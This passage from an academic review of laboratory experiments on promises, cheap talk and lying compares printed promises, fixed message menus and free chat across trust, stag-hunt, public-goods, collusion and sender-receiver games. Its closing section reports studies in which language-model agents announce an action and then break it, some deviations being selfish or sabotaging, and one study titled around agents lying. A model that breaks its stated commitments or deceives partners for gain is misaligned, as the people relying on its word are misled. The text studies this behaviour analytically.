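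The caution seems right. All five of their comparisons pointed towards guilt aversion, and they note that this would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time. But that figure treats the comparisons as independent, when they come from the same players. Two of the five also concern what first players believed and did, and a first player may distrust a printed promise even if the second player would find it painful to break. The most direct test of a fixed cost of lying is whether second players kept their promises, and this didn't differ significantly between the two formats.

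Guilt aversion is also hard to refute by comparing message formats. The theory doesn't specify which messages people believe, so it fits the results whether or not printed promises raise expectations. And second players who plan to roll may assume that others expect it of them, in which case their choice would be producing the belief.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated promises from expectations by switching partners. Pairs chatted, and then a random draw decided which member would choose whether to roll. Half of these deciders got a new partner, who didn't know about the switch. The deciders did know, and they could read the new partner's earlier chat. Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they faced the person they had promised. They rolled only 54% of the time when they faced someone who had received the same kind of promise from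 a third person, although they thought both kinds of partner had about the same expectations. Guilt over disappointed expectations can't explain that gap, so people seem to care about keeping their own word.

Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, came to a similar view by discarding half of the messages in the same trust game. Both players knew when a message had been discarded. Among second players whose message was discarded, 14 of the 36 who had written a promise rolled, compared with 2 of the 18 who hadn't. The promise writers may already have been more trustworthy, though Ismayilov and Potters argue that this can't fully explain the difference.

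Expectations also matter. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied the chance that a promiser would be free to act, which changed how far people could count on the promise, and the promisers' behaviour changed too. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (2019) reports that people feel bound by a promise whatever the other person expects, and that they also dislike disappointing expectations that no promise created.

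Recipients seem to understand that a promise is personal. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, told players how likely partners were to be switched. On a scale from 0 to 1, recipients of a promise rated their prospects at 0.74 when the chance of a switch was 25%, and at 0.55 when it was 75%. A first player who believes that people keep their own word may well wonder whether a sheet that everyone received counts as the sender's word.

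### How much of the gap comes from the format?

The two message treatments differed in their instructions as well as in who wrote the promise. Only the printed-promise instructions included a line stating that the promise wasn't binding. Charness and Dufwenberg added it so that nobody would keep a promise because they mistakenly thought they had to, and in the free-message sessions they usually made the same point aloud when someone asked a question. But the line gave first players a reason to discount the promise, so it may account for some of the missing trust.

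The samples are also small. Joint cooperation was higher with free messages than with the printed promise, but the rough 95% interval for the difference is 1 to 41 percentage points. For the printed promise compared with the observed rate without messages, the interval is about −8 to 27 points, so the data are compatible with the promise having no effect or a large benefit.

Results from other laboratories add to the doubt. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) ran the same game in Amsterdam with free messages from the second player. Only 7 of 30 pairs (23%) reached In and Roll, a smaller share than with the printed promise in California. They had no silent treatment for comparison, so free messages may still have helped, but experimenters can't count on the 50% rate from the Californian experiment.

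Another possible cause is that the printed sheet prompted people to promise, whereas people who wrote free messages volunteered their promises. In the main treatment of the Amsterdam experiment, the first player could write first. Of 84 first players, 61 asked the second player to roll or to promise to roll, and 58 of them got a promise. They trusted these promises 86% of the time. First players trusted volunteered promises 67% of the time when they had no chance to ask, and 50% when they could have asked but didn't. Second players kept about half of their promises whether or not the first player had asked for them.

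Prompting alone therefore doesn't make a promise worthless. The people who asked may already have been more trusting, which would explain part of the higher figure. Still, a promise made at a partner's request is a kind of agreement between the two, unlike a sheet that an experimenter hands to everyone. The same doubt applies to the language models' announcements in Shi and colleagues' study, because the researchers assigned those too.

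### Other prewritten promises

Charness and Dufwenberg describe two earlier trust experiments in which the experimenters had fixed what second players could promise. In one, by Glaeser and co-authors, the promise was to return at least as much money as the first player sent. More people returned exactly that amount, but the average return didn't change. In the other, by Andreoni, second players could offer a refund they could later refuse. Those who made the offer behaved better, but first players didn't trust it. The printed promise in California may have had a similar effect, since second players chose Roll more often than they did without messages, but first players didn't choose In more often.

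Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, changed the wording of a fixed menu of messages. In their game, the receiver can take a safe €9.75 or rely on the sender. A reliable sender earns €5 and gives the receiver €10, while an unreliable one earns €4.75 and leaves the receiver with €3. The sender has no reason to betray the receiver, but the receiver gains at most €0.25 by relying on the sender, so a 4% risk of betrayal makes the safe choice better. Players met a new partner in each of ten rounds.

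The share of pairs reaching the efficient outcome was 41% without messages and 53% with a menu that included "I will choose" messages. When Jacquemet and colleagues changed the wording to "I promise to choose", the rate was only 34%. Senders behaved much as before, but receivers relied on them less. Jacquemet and colleagues suggest that a broken promise may do more damage than a broken announcement. They ran only two sessions with this wording, so the drop below 41% may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the word "promise" helped.

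A signed oath did help. Before entering the laboratory, each participant was invited, alone in a separate room with an experimenter, to sign a form swearing to tell the truth. Nine in ten signed. With the plain "I will choose" menu, 75% of these pairs reached the efficient outcome. In other sessions, where participants took the oath but couldn't send messages, 36% did, so the oath seems to have worked by making the messages more credible. The experimenters wrote both the oath and the menu, so people can evidently take prewritten words seriously if they commit to them in a deliberate, personal act, at least when lying gains them nothing.

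The oath experiment also provides a way to detect incapacity. Jacquemet and colleagues compared their results with those of receivers who knew they were playing a computer that always chose the reliable action. These receivers had no reason to play safe, yet they reached the efficient outcome only 77% of the time. The rate under oath was nearly the same, at 75%, so the remaining failures under oath probably came from poor reasoning rather than distrust.

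### What the printed promise alone would have suggested

If Charness and Dufwenberg had tried only silence and the printed promise, they would have seen little improvement. Second players broke 16 of 41 promises, and first players were no more willing to trust than without a message. The obvious conclusion would have been that second players wanted the $14, first players knew it, and talk couldn't help.

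The pairs in the free-message treatment show where that conclusion goes wrong. The counts below follow from the published totals.

| Choices in the pair | No message | Printed promise | Free message |
|---|---|---|---|
| In and Roll | 9 | 14 | 21 |
| Out, though the second player chose Roll | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| In, but the second player didn't roll | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Out, and the second player didn't roll | 9 | 9 | 4 |
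| All pairs | 45 | 48 | 42 |

With the printed promise, 29% of pairs failed only because the first player stayed out, compared with 17% when second players could write freely. The share of pairs in which the second player took the $14 after being trusted was almost the same, at 23% with the printed promise and 24% with free messages. Free messages seem to have reduced distrust but had little effect on temptation. An experimenter who used only the printed promise would have been roughly right about how many second players would exploit a partner's trust, but would have mistaken the first players' doubts for a settled unwillingness to cooperate.

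The joint outcome alone would also have made the second players look more selfish than they were. With the printed promise, only 14 pairs cooperated, but 28 of the 48 second players had chosen to give up $4.

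## Announcements and chat when each player gains by defecting

In a prisoner's dilemma and similar games, every player can gain by betraying a partner, not just the second player as in the trust game, so everyone has a reason to distrust an announcement of cooperation. Yet in several of these games people cooperated at high rates once they could chat, after announcements made with letters or numbers had hardly helped. Because a conversation can change what people want to do, this doesn't show that they had wanted to cooperate all along and had only misjudged each other.

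### A stag hunt with a third action

Charness and colleagues added a third action, C, to a stag hunt for their network experiment. The table shows how many points a player earns.

| Player's action | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 110 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 110 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Without C, this is Aumann's example with the payoffs multiplied by ten. A is the safe action and B is the efficient one. With C, two players can earn 100 each, the highest joint total in the game. But A gives a higher payoff than C whatever the other player does, so mutual C is not an equilibrium. A player who expects C gains only 10 points by choosing something else, so the temptation to defect is small. The risk of choosing C is much larger, because a player who chooses it against A gets nothing instead of 70.

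Participants were linked by computer in networks of eight, each with four neighbours. Before each choice, they had 90 seconds to message their neighbours. In some sessions they could send only the letter A, B or C, which they could change as often as they liked, and in others they could chat freely. After everyone had chosen, the computer paired each player with one neighbour at random. Participants played 40 rounds, and the computer reshuffled the networks each round within a fixed set of 16 people. A player's neighbours were also linked to one another in the clustered network but not in the unclustered one.

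| | Silence | Letters | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose C, clustered network | 8.7% | 13.2% | 92.5% |
| Chose C, unclustered network | 9.5% | 15.2% | 99.1% |
| Chose C after announcing it, clustered | – | 26% | 90% |
| Chose C after announcing it, unclustered | – | 25% | 99.6% |
| Average points, clustered | 67.6 | 68.9 | 94.1 |
| Average points, unclustered | 67.5 | 68.5 | 99.3 |

Every set of 16 people who could chat chose C more often than any set who couldn't. About half of the players without chat chose C at first, but they soon stopped. Players who announced A by letter nearly always chose it, so the letters carried some information. Announcements of C became less reliable, and before the tenth period players were breaking more than half of them.

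Two further treatments help explain why the letters failed. When Charness and colleagues removed C and left the ordinary stag hunt, letters raised the share of players choosing B from a little over 10% to 75%. So the same kind of menu worked well in a game where Aumann had argued that announcements should carry no information. In the other treatment, players kept all three actions but exchanged letters only with the person they would play. They chose C 30.5% of the time, about twice as often as in the networks. Not knowing which neighbour they would face evidently discouraged people from choosing C, but most still chose something else when they knew.

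The letters also failed to get players to choose B in the three-action game. Mutual B is an equilibrium and pays both players more than mutual A, but with letters, players chose B only 2% to 4% of the time. Charness and colleagues suggest that the early failures to reach C destroyed the trust players needed to choose B. The failure to reach B looks like miscoordination, since a player who expected the other to choose B would have done best by choosing it too.

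### Why players believed the chat

Charness and colleagues use a model of credibility to explain the gap between letters and chat. In the model, one player can announce C or stay silent, and then both choose. Players who reach mutual C get a bonus *b* on top of their points, because they like efficient outcomes. A player who announces C and then chooses something else incurs a psychological penalty *x*.

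Suppose *x* is 45 points. A sender who announces C and then defects gets at most 110 − 45 = 65, but would get at least 70 by staying silent and choosing A. A false announcement is therefore never worthwhile, and a receiver who works this out can believe the message. The receiver will then choose C too if *b* is more than 10, because mutual C gives 100 + *b* and defecting gives 110. If *x* is only 20, a false announcement could get the sender 90, so the receiver can no longer rule it out.

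The model produces a gap between the formats because Charness and colleagues assume that *x* is higher in chat. They cite evidence that people dislike lying more in messages they have written themselves, but know of no direct evidence that elaborating on a lie makes people more averse to telling it. The comparison of free and printed promises in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game didn't settle the matter either.

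Chatters who announced nothing still chose C 97% of the time. This is also hard to explain by a reluctance to break that period's announcement, since they had made none. They may have felt bound by an understanding that had spread through the set of 16, or wanted to keep a profitable habit going.

In the first five periods, 44% of messages appealed to the benefit of everyone choosing C, and 17% were promises. In the last five, 74% were small talk. Players seem to have agreed early to choose C and then chatted to stay on good terms. Agreement spread more easily in the unclustered network, where a message was more likely to reach people who had not already heard the idea from a mutual neighbour.

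Expectations also mattered. In both formats, players were more likely to carry out an announcement of C when more of their neighbours had announced it and when past announcements had proved true. This is consistent with the model, in which a sender with little aversion to lying may keep or break an announcement depending on what they expect others to do. With letters, each broken announcement gave other players less reason to keep their own.

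### Numbers and chat in public-goods games

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to put into an account that benefits the whole group. In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) gave each member of a group of four 10 experimental dollars in each of ten periods. Every dollar in the group account paid 40 cents to each member, so a contributor lost 60 cents on it while the group gained 60. Each player earned $16 per period if everyone contributed everything and $10 if nobody contributed anything.

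In one treatment, players typed a "possible" contribution before every period, saw the others' numbers and could revise their own for up to 90 seconds. In another, they chatted online before the first, fourth and seventh periods. In a third, they talked face to face for five minutes before the first period.

| | Silence | Numbers | Chat | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
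| Average contribution | $4.75 | $4.68 | $8.14 | $9.62 |
| Contribution in the first period | $6.29 | $6.57 | $9.33 | $10.00 |
| Contribution in the last period | $1.94 | $1.95 | $5.21 | $7.81 |
| Average earnings per period | $12.85 | $12.89 | $14.88 | $15.77 |

Groups that could chat contributed significantly more than groups that exchanged numbers (*p* = 0.004), even though they had fewer opportunities to communicate. Open threats can't explain the difference, because an experimenter read every chat message before passing it on and blocked threats and offers of side payments. Excluding idle talk, about a quarter of the messages discussed the best strategy, and most of the rest expressed commitment or team spirit.

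*Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004) found that numerical announcements helped some groups and harmed others, though they seem to have had no effect on average. The three most cooperative groups with announcements contributed more than the three most cooperative silent groups in nine of the ten periods. The three least cooperative groups with announcements contributed less than their silent counterparts, also in nine of the ten periods. With so few groups, some of this spread may be due to chance.

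False announcements are a likely reason for the bad outcomes. Bochet and Putterman studied 22 groups, half of which could also fine their members, and compared what players announced in the first four periods with what they gave. For each extra dollar in a group's average shortfall, contributions in periods five to nine were 95 cents lower. Groups with less honest members might have contributed less anyway, but players clearly weren't ignoring the announcements. An average effect of zero can therefore hide the fact that members of some groups used announcements to coordinate while members of others used them to exploit each other.

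Bochet and Putterman then let players add "I promise to contribute" and an amount after exchanging numbers. This did not significantly raise contributions in the ordinary game, but it did in a version where players could pay 25 cents to reduce another member's earnings by a dollar. In that version, players fined members who broke a promise more heavily than their low contributions alone would explain. A prewritten promise was thus more useful when the other players could enforce it. As with the printed promise in the trust game, the instructions said the promise wasn't binding. Some participants chuckled at this line, and it may have weakened the promise.

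Chat did not remove the temptation to free-ride. Contributions fell to $7.75 in the third period and $6.92 in the sixth, just before players could chat again, and then recovered to at least $9. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players defected just before a chat because they expected to repair the damage during it. One player switched from giving everything to giving nothing just before a chat, then begged the others to believe it had been a typing error. When players who could chat could also fine each other, the average contribution in the last period was $8.75, compared with $5.21 without fines. This suggests that some people who cooperated after a chat were still ready to defect if they could do so without being punished.

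### When only some people need to contribute

In a threshold game, a group gets the benefit once enough members contribute, so a player may have good reason to contribute. In *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017) used groups of three in which two contributions were enough and each player knew only their own cost of contributing. A player's contribution changes the result only if exactly one of the other two contributes. This happens half the time if each of the others contributes with probability 1/2. If both are certain to contribute, a third contribution is wasted.

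The players therefore have to work out who should contribute as well as whether they can trust each other. Palfrey and co-authors compared three forms of communication: choosing between two messages, choosing from a larger set of numbers, and open chat. Only chat produced significant gains in efficiency, and it brought groups up to the theoretical limit for that form of communication. *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991) reported an earlier experiment with the same threshold and two possible messages. Players responded strongly to the messages they received but were less systematic about what they sent. Even if receivers take messages seriously, they may coordinate badly when senders use the same message in different ways.

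### Price announcements among sellers

Sellers who jointly keep prices high harm their customers but cooperate with each other. Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, had students play sellers of identical products. If two sellers with equal costs both charge 102, each earns 1,680 per period. If one cuts its price to 101 while the other stays at 102, it takes the whole market and earns 2,831. If both charge the competitive price of 54, each earns only 528.

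The same sellers stayed together for at least 40 periods, with an 80% chance of another period after that. One period at the competitive price would earn a seller 1,152 less than one at the high price, just enough to offset the gain from undercutting. A lasting high price can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, whereas mutual C was not an equilibrium of the network game.

In one treatment, each seller could announce a single price before setting the real one. This had almost no effect on groups of three, which charged 57.7 on average in the second half of the experiment, compared with 56.3 without communication. The exception was pairs with equal costs. They set the same price, above the competitive level, in an average of 13.0 of the 40 periods, up from 5.3 without communication, though the increase was not statistically significant. Four of these 12 pairs earned higher and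 steadier profits than any of the 12 pairs that could not communicate. Announcements therefore made collusion possible for some pairs but did not reliably produce it.

Harrington and colleagues suggest that sellers with equal costs can easily settle on equal prices and equal sales. Pairs with unequal costs may also need to agree on how to divide the sales, which they couldn't do by announcing a price. These pairs charged more when they could make announcements, but they were no better at setting the same price. The problem with three sellers is that the second may trust the first's high announcement but doubt that the third does.

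When Harrington and colleagues let sellers chat, the sellers coordinated on high prices in all the markets tested: pairs with equal costs, pairs with unequal costs and groups of four. Much of the earlier failure was plausibly due to miscoordination, because high prices could be an equilibrium and the sellers had lacked a way to agree on the details. But chat also lets a seller threaten to answer any price cut with a price war, which is hard to do by announcing one number, so some sellers may have kept prices high only because they feared retaliation.

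### Why success in chat doesn't identify the cause

In the network game, two people with different motives could behave identically, both in silence and in chat. Suppose both think that a partner will choose either A or C. Ann gets a bonus of 20 points from mutual C and doesn't mind breaking promises. Ben cares only about his own points, except that breaking a promise is as bad for him as losing 40 points. If *p* is the probability that the partner chooses C, choosing A is worth 70 + 40*p* points to either of them, before subtracting anything for a broken promise. Choosing C is worth 120*p* to Ann, so she chooses it when *p* is above 7/8. C is worth only 100*p* to Ben, which is always less than A, so he chooses A unless he has promised C. After that promise, A is worth 30 + 40*p* to him, so he chooses C when *p* is above 1/2.

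| | Silence, *p* = 10% | No promise, certain that the partner will choose C | Has promised C in chat, *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | C | C |
| Ben | A | A | C |

Ann would cooperate without making a promise if she were certain that her partner would cooperate, but Ben would not. So when they can't communicate, Ann's failure to cooperate is miscoordination and Ben's is deliberate conflict. Chat gets both of them to choose C because it makes them expect more cooperation from their partners and also lets them make promises. An experimenter could tell Ann and Ben apart by informing each of them, before they had promised anything, that their partner had already chosen C.

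Knowing that a menu of fixed messages failed helps little in the comparison. Ann and Ben would both have chosen A in the letter treatment if they had seen people break most announcements and Ben had not regarded a letter as a promise. Chat might also have overcome incapacity, since, as Bochet and Putterman point out, people who grasp a dilemma quickly can explain it to the others.

The network experiment does support a narrower inference. Players with letters and players with chat faced the same payoffs and had the same 90 seconds with the same number of neighbours, so the low rate of C with letters didn't come from preferences that would have led people to defect under any form of communication. Letters worked in the ordinary stag hunt, so neither the network nor the menu alone explains their failure here. Bare announcements became much less useful when the game added an efficient action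 that each player gained by abandoning. Conversation overcame this problem, perhaps by reassuring people like Ann, by creating an obligation for people like Ben, or both.

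## Numbers and sentences when one side has private information

A statement about a fact is true or false when it is made, whereas an announcement of cooperation becomes true or false only when the sender acts. So if one player has private information that the experimenter can also see, the experimenter can count lies directly. In many such experiments, though, the informed player can only name a number. A player who would rather hedge, explain or stay vague must either reveal the exact truth or lie, so restricting messages to numbers may cause some of the lies that the experiment counts.

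### Letting people be vague

Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, gave the same people a narrow set of allowed reports and a wider one. Each participant saw a random whole number from 1 to 10 and earned 50 cents for every point they reported. They had to report a single number in one task but could report several in the other, where a computer picked one of the reported numbers to set their pay. A report counted as a lie only if it left out the true number.

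In the sessions where participants were anonymous but the experimenters could see the draws, 42 of 97 people (43%) lied when they had to name one number, and 30 (31%) lied when they could name several. Sixteen of the 42 liars told the truth when they could name several numbers, while four people who had told the truth with one number lied with several. Someone who drew a 5 could report both 5 and 10 without lying and earn as much on average as for reporting 7.5.

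With the wider menu, the mean report rose from 7.6 to 8.1, counting each vague report as the average of its numbers. The mean rose partly because people who told the truth in both tasks now added higher numbers to their reports. Restricting people to a single number did cause some of the lies, but many people used the wider menu to mislead without lying.

### A slider or a text box

These participants reported only to the experimenters. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) studies messages to another player who had to act on them. The sender sees a target, a random whole number from −100 to 100. The receiver sees only the sender's message and then chooses an action from the same range. The receiver earns most by matching the target, and the sender earns most if the action is higher than the target by a fixed gap, which both players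 know. If the target is 10 and the gap is 80, the receiver's ideal action is 10 and the sender's is 90. Each player loses one point for every unit between the action and their ideal.

With a gap of 80, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, but with a gap of 40 there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals only whether the target is below −80. In earlier experiments, senders exaggerated but still revealed more than the theory predicts, which is called overcommunication. A receiver can learn a lot even from a sender who exaggerates, if the sender always adds about 40. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, researchers are still studying whether language models share such human biases.

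Minozzi and Woon suspected that the menus in those experiments caused the overcommunication. A sender who wants to reveal only that the target isn't very low can easily write that, but can't express it with one number, so they expected less overcommunication in ordinary language. In their experiment, 36 people played with a slider for choosing a number and 38 with a text box. Only the sender could write, and players met a random partner in each of 30 rounds.

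Three research assistants sorted all 570 texts to make them comparable. About 72% named a specific target or action, 13% gave loose descriptions such as "a medium positive number", 4% gave a range and 11% contained nothing relevant. Because many messages had no number to check, Minozzi and Woon mainly compared the receiver's action with the target. They checked the accuracy of the claims only for messages with usable numbers.

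| | Slider | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between target and action | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Average distance between target and action | 43.6 | 39.0 |
| Estimated error in numerical claims, gap of 80 | 80 | 54 |
| Estimated error in numerical claims, gap of 40 | 63 | 30 |

Receivers learned more from text than from the slider, contrary to Minozzi and Woon's expectation. Senders still exaggerated in text, but less. When the target was 0 and the gap was 80, Minozzi and Woon's estimates imply an average claim of about 63 with the slider and 46 in text. With the smaller gap, the figures were 58 and 29. Each format had only three sessions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

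The numbers in the texts may have been more accurate partly because senders who would have lied with the slider wrote something vague instead. Wood (2022), in *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, found that senders were more accurate, and receivers trusted them more, when senders could use vague messages as well as precise ones. In Wood's model, moderately honest senders use vague messages to avoid outright lies, which makes the remaining precise messages more reliable. Comparing actions with targets avoids this selection problem because it covers every message.

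Senders gained most from the text box. With the larger gap, they earned $1.16 more per round, while receivers earned only 14 cents more, an amount that could easily be due to chance. With the smaller gap, each side gained just under 40 cents, but neither gain was statistically significant. The senders' gain doesn't seem to have come mainly at the receivers' expense. With the larger gap, the share of actions between the two players' ideals rose by about 17 percentage points when senders could use text. When an action falls outside that range, both players would earn more if it were closer.

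One sender wrote, "Your target is 75, but can you put 90 cause I'm honest, pleaseeee". This message separates a claim about the target from a request for a higher action. With the slider, a sender who wanted to ask for 90 could only send 90, which would look like a false claim about the target. Some false numbers may therefore be requests that senders had no other way to make with the slider.

### One manager and two informed agents

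In *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, Brandts and Cooper (2025) designed a game in which two agents know which of five payoff tables (games 1 to 5) is in force, but their manager doesn't. Each agent needs an action from 1 to 5, and it is costly if the two differ. One agent always prefers that both use action 5, and the other that both use action 1. The manager earns the sum of the agents' payoffs, which is highest when both actions match the number of the game.

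In game 1, for instance, the first agent gets 26 and the second 54 if both use action 1. They get 32 each if both use action 3, and the first gets 38 and the second 10 if both use action 5. So if the manager is choosing the actions, the first agent would like the manager to think it is game 5. In theory, the manager can't rely on anything the agents report and does best to choose action 3 every time. This safe outcome pays the agents equally in all five games but makes no use of what they know.

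Groups of three stayed together for 18 rounds and learned after each round which game they had played. In some treatments the agents chose their own actions, with or without the manager's advice, and in others the manager chose for both agents. When messages were structured, agents could propose actions to each other, the manager could recommend actions, or, if the manager was choosing the actions, each agent had to tell the manager which game it was. In the chat treatments, participants had two minutes to write whatever they liked.

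The table shows how total earnings in the last nine rounds compared with the safe outcome. 0% means the group earned as much as if it had always played safe, and 100% means it earned the highest possible total.

| Who chose the actions | No messages | Structured messages | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, without advice | −108% | −58% | 14% |
| Agents, with the manager's advice | – | −77% | 3% |
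| Manager | – | 7% | 44% |

Only the combination of manager control and three-way chat did significantly better than the safe outcome. The manager could prevent mismatched actions alone, but needed honest reports to choose the best action. In the last nine rounds, chat produced far fewer lies than a menu of fixed messages. The expanded menu comes from a later treatment.

| When the manager chose | Must name a game | Expanded menu | Chat |
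|---|---|---|---|
| Agent lied | 41.6% | 28.6% | 1.0% |
| Agent told the truth | 58.4% | 63.6% | 48.3% |
| Agent didn't name a game | – | 7.8% | 50.7% |
| Manager heard the truth and no contradiction | 30.9% | 49.8% | 77.4% |

Individual agents did not tell the truth more often in chat. They mostly stayed silent where others had lied. This silence was probably not an attempt to hide the facts, because agents who wanted to hide something would have gone silent mainly when the truth was bad for them. Over all 18 rounds, chatting agents named the true game 47% of the time both when it was the worst one for them and when it was the best. With the basic menu, these figures were 25% and 88%. Silence in chat was also often harmless, because the other agent had already reported the game or the group was going to play safe anyway.

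Brandts and Cooper designed the expanded menu to find out which feature of chat kept people honest. Agents could report a game or stay silent, vouch for their own honesty, and support or accuse the other agent. Managers could ask which game it was and request the truth. Everyone could send these messages as often as they liked for 45 seconds. Agents accused the other agent of lying after 79% of false first reports, but no accused agent switched to the truth, and 91% repeated a false report. Requests for the truth seemed to help, but managers in the chat treatment hardly ever made them. Fear of exposure and direct appeals therefore can't explain why people almost never lied in chat.

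The buttons still couldn't express much of what people wrote in chat. In 91% of the chat rounds with a manager in control, somebody suggested which actions to choose, and in 44% somebody discussed fairness. An agent who had only the buttons and disliked the best action for game 1 had to lie about the game to get a different action. In chat, the same agent could admit that it was game 1 and argue for action 3 because it paid both agents equally. This may account for some of the honesty in chat, but nobody has tested it. Brandts and Cooper think it more likely that the buttons couldn't convey nuances of language, or that chatting made people feel closer to each other. People may also dislike lying in their own words more than lying with a button, which the trust-game experiments did not rule out.

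The basic menu failed partly because agents lied and partly because managers were unable to use reliable reports. When both agents named the same game, they were telling the truth 98% of the time, yet managers failed to choose the matching action in 18% of these cases. If managers had followed matching reports and otherwise played safe, they would have achieved 24% of the possible gain over the 18 rounds. Instead, they did slightly worse than the safe outcome. An experimenter who looked only at the lying rate would miss the managers' part in the failure.

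### Reading a false report

Free language nearly eliminated lies in Brandts and Cooper's experiment but only reduced exaggeration in Minozzi and Woon's. Senders in Minozzi and Woon's game wrote to a partner who couldn't reply and would probably be someone else in the next round. Brandts and Cooper's agents talked with the same two people each round, who would remember a lie. But repeated play isn't enough to keep people honest, because the groups with the basic menu also stayed together and their agents lied 42% of the time. Brandts and Cooper didn't test chat among changing partners, so chat may work only in lasting groups.

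The number of people talking may matter too. Brandts and Cooper cite an experiment by Lundquist and co-authors in which one person sent a single free-form message and there was no other communication. Deceptive lies were less common than with restricted messages, but the rate was still 40%. Who decides also matters, because lying to someone who has no control over the outcome brings little benefit. When Brandts and Cooper's managers could only give advice, the coders found no lies in the chat.

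In Minozzi and Woon's game, a false number is weak evidence of hostility. The sender's payoffs give a reason to ask for a higher action, and receivers may expect some exaggeration. Suppose receivers subtract 40 from every claim. If the target is 20 and the sender reports it truthfully, they will think it is −20, so even a sender who only wants them to learn the true target has to report 60.

The false reports to Brandts and Cooper's managers look self-interested. Agents lied most when the truth was worst for them, and only 4% of all messages were false in a direction that favoured the other agent, so confusion can't explain much of the lying. But people from the same student population hardly ever lied in chat under the same payoffs. A lie told through a fixed message therefore shows what an agent will do when forced to name a game, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent would deceive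 a manager in conversation.

A lie can help people cooperate. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), two players decide one after the other whether to contribute to a project. Only the first, the leader, knows whether its value is low, intermediate or high. The second player sees the leader's decision and reads the leader's message before deciding. When the value is intermediate, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 90 if both contribute and 40 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets 30 and the other player gets 100. A selfish second player won't contribute if they know the value is intermediate, but will if they think intermediate and high are equally likely.

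When leaders had to name one value, they named a false one in 72% of the intermediate cases. When they could also name several values or leave the message blank, they named a single false value in 32% of those cases, though some of their vaguer messages may also have been false. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

When the value was intermediate and leaders with the narrow menu lied about it, they contributed 63% of the time. Nearly all of these leaders had claimed that the value was high, which encouraged the second player to contribute too. In 20% of all intermediate-value cases, the leader claimed a high value but contributed nothing, which would pay 100 if the second player believed the claim and contributed. The false message was the same in both cases, so Serra-Garcia and colleagues could tell cooperative leaders from potential exploiters only because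 they also recorded whether the leaders contributed.

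## Language models that announce an action and then choose

When a person breaks a promise in a laboratory game, the experimenter usually can't tell whether they ever meant to keep it. Researchers who work with language models can look more closely by assigning a model an announcement and checking whether it acts accordingly, or by having it write a private plan before it announces anything. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi and colleagues, April 2026) assigned the announcements. *When Agents Lie* (Shi and colleagues, July 2026) let models make their own announcements and also collected private plans. In both studies, models often announced one action and took another, but many of these mismatches had nothing to do with exploiting anyone.

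### Announcements that the models did not choose

Both studies use the same six games.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | A volunteer gets 0; everyone else gets 1 if somebody volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The value of the dish minus an equal share of the bill |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 |
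| Fishing | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Agents keep their catch, but all get 0 if the total exceeds three fish per agent |
| Public goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | Agents keep the rest and share 1.5 times the total contribution equally |
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice the agent's own |

In the April study, Shi and colleagues tested nine models, one at a time. They told each model what it had publicly announced and what two to four other agents had announced, then asked for its actual choice and a brief reason. The other agents existed only in the prompt. They also told the model to maximise its own payout. They tested every combination of the model's possible announcements and the possible summaries of the others' announcements, asking five times for each combination and using the most common answer.

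They then sorted the deviations by how each would affect the agent and the group if the others did as they had announced. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of deviation when it was possible.

| Deviation | Agent's payoff | Group's outcome | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Gets no worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Gets worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Improves | 27.7% |
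| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not improve | 19.3% |

Suppose that, with three agents fishing, the lake collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced a catch of 2, and the other two agents have announced 4 each. If all three keep to this, the total is 10 and everyone gets nothing. If the model catches 1 instead, it saves the lake and earns 1, which is a win-win deviation. If it catches 0, it saves the lake but still earns nothing, which is altruistic. If it catches 3, 4 or 5, the lake collapses anyway. All three agents are better off if the model breaks its word and catches 1, yet this adds to the deviation rate just as free-riding would.

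On average, the models departed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. In groups of three, the average was 56.7%, of which about 29 percentage points were win-win deviations, 15 selfish, 9 sabotaging and 3 altruistic. Only about a quarter of the deviations helped the agent at the group's expense. The mix depends on which games are used, because the volunteer and bar games offer no selfish deviations and the diner and public-goods games offer no win-win ones. Some of the sabotage may be failed free-riding. An agent that goes back on an announcement to volunteer may hope that somebody else will volunteer, but its choice counts as sabotage if nobody else had announced that they would.

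### Does an assigned announcement count as a promise?

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities to deviate. They argue that a model which abandons an assigned commitment would probably abandon its own as well.

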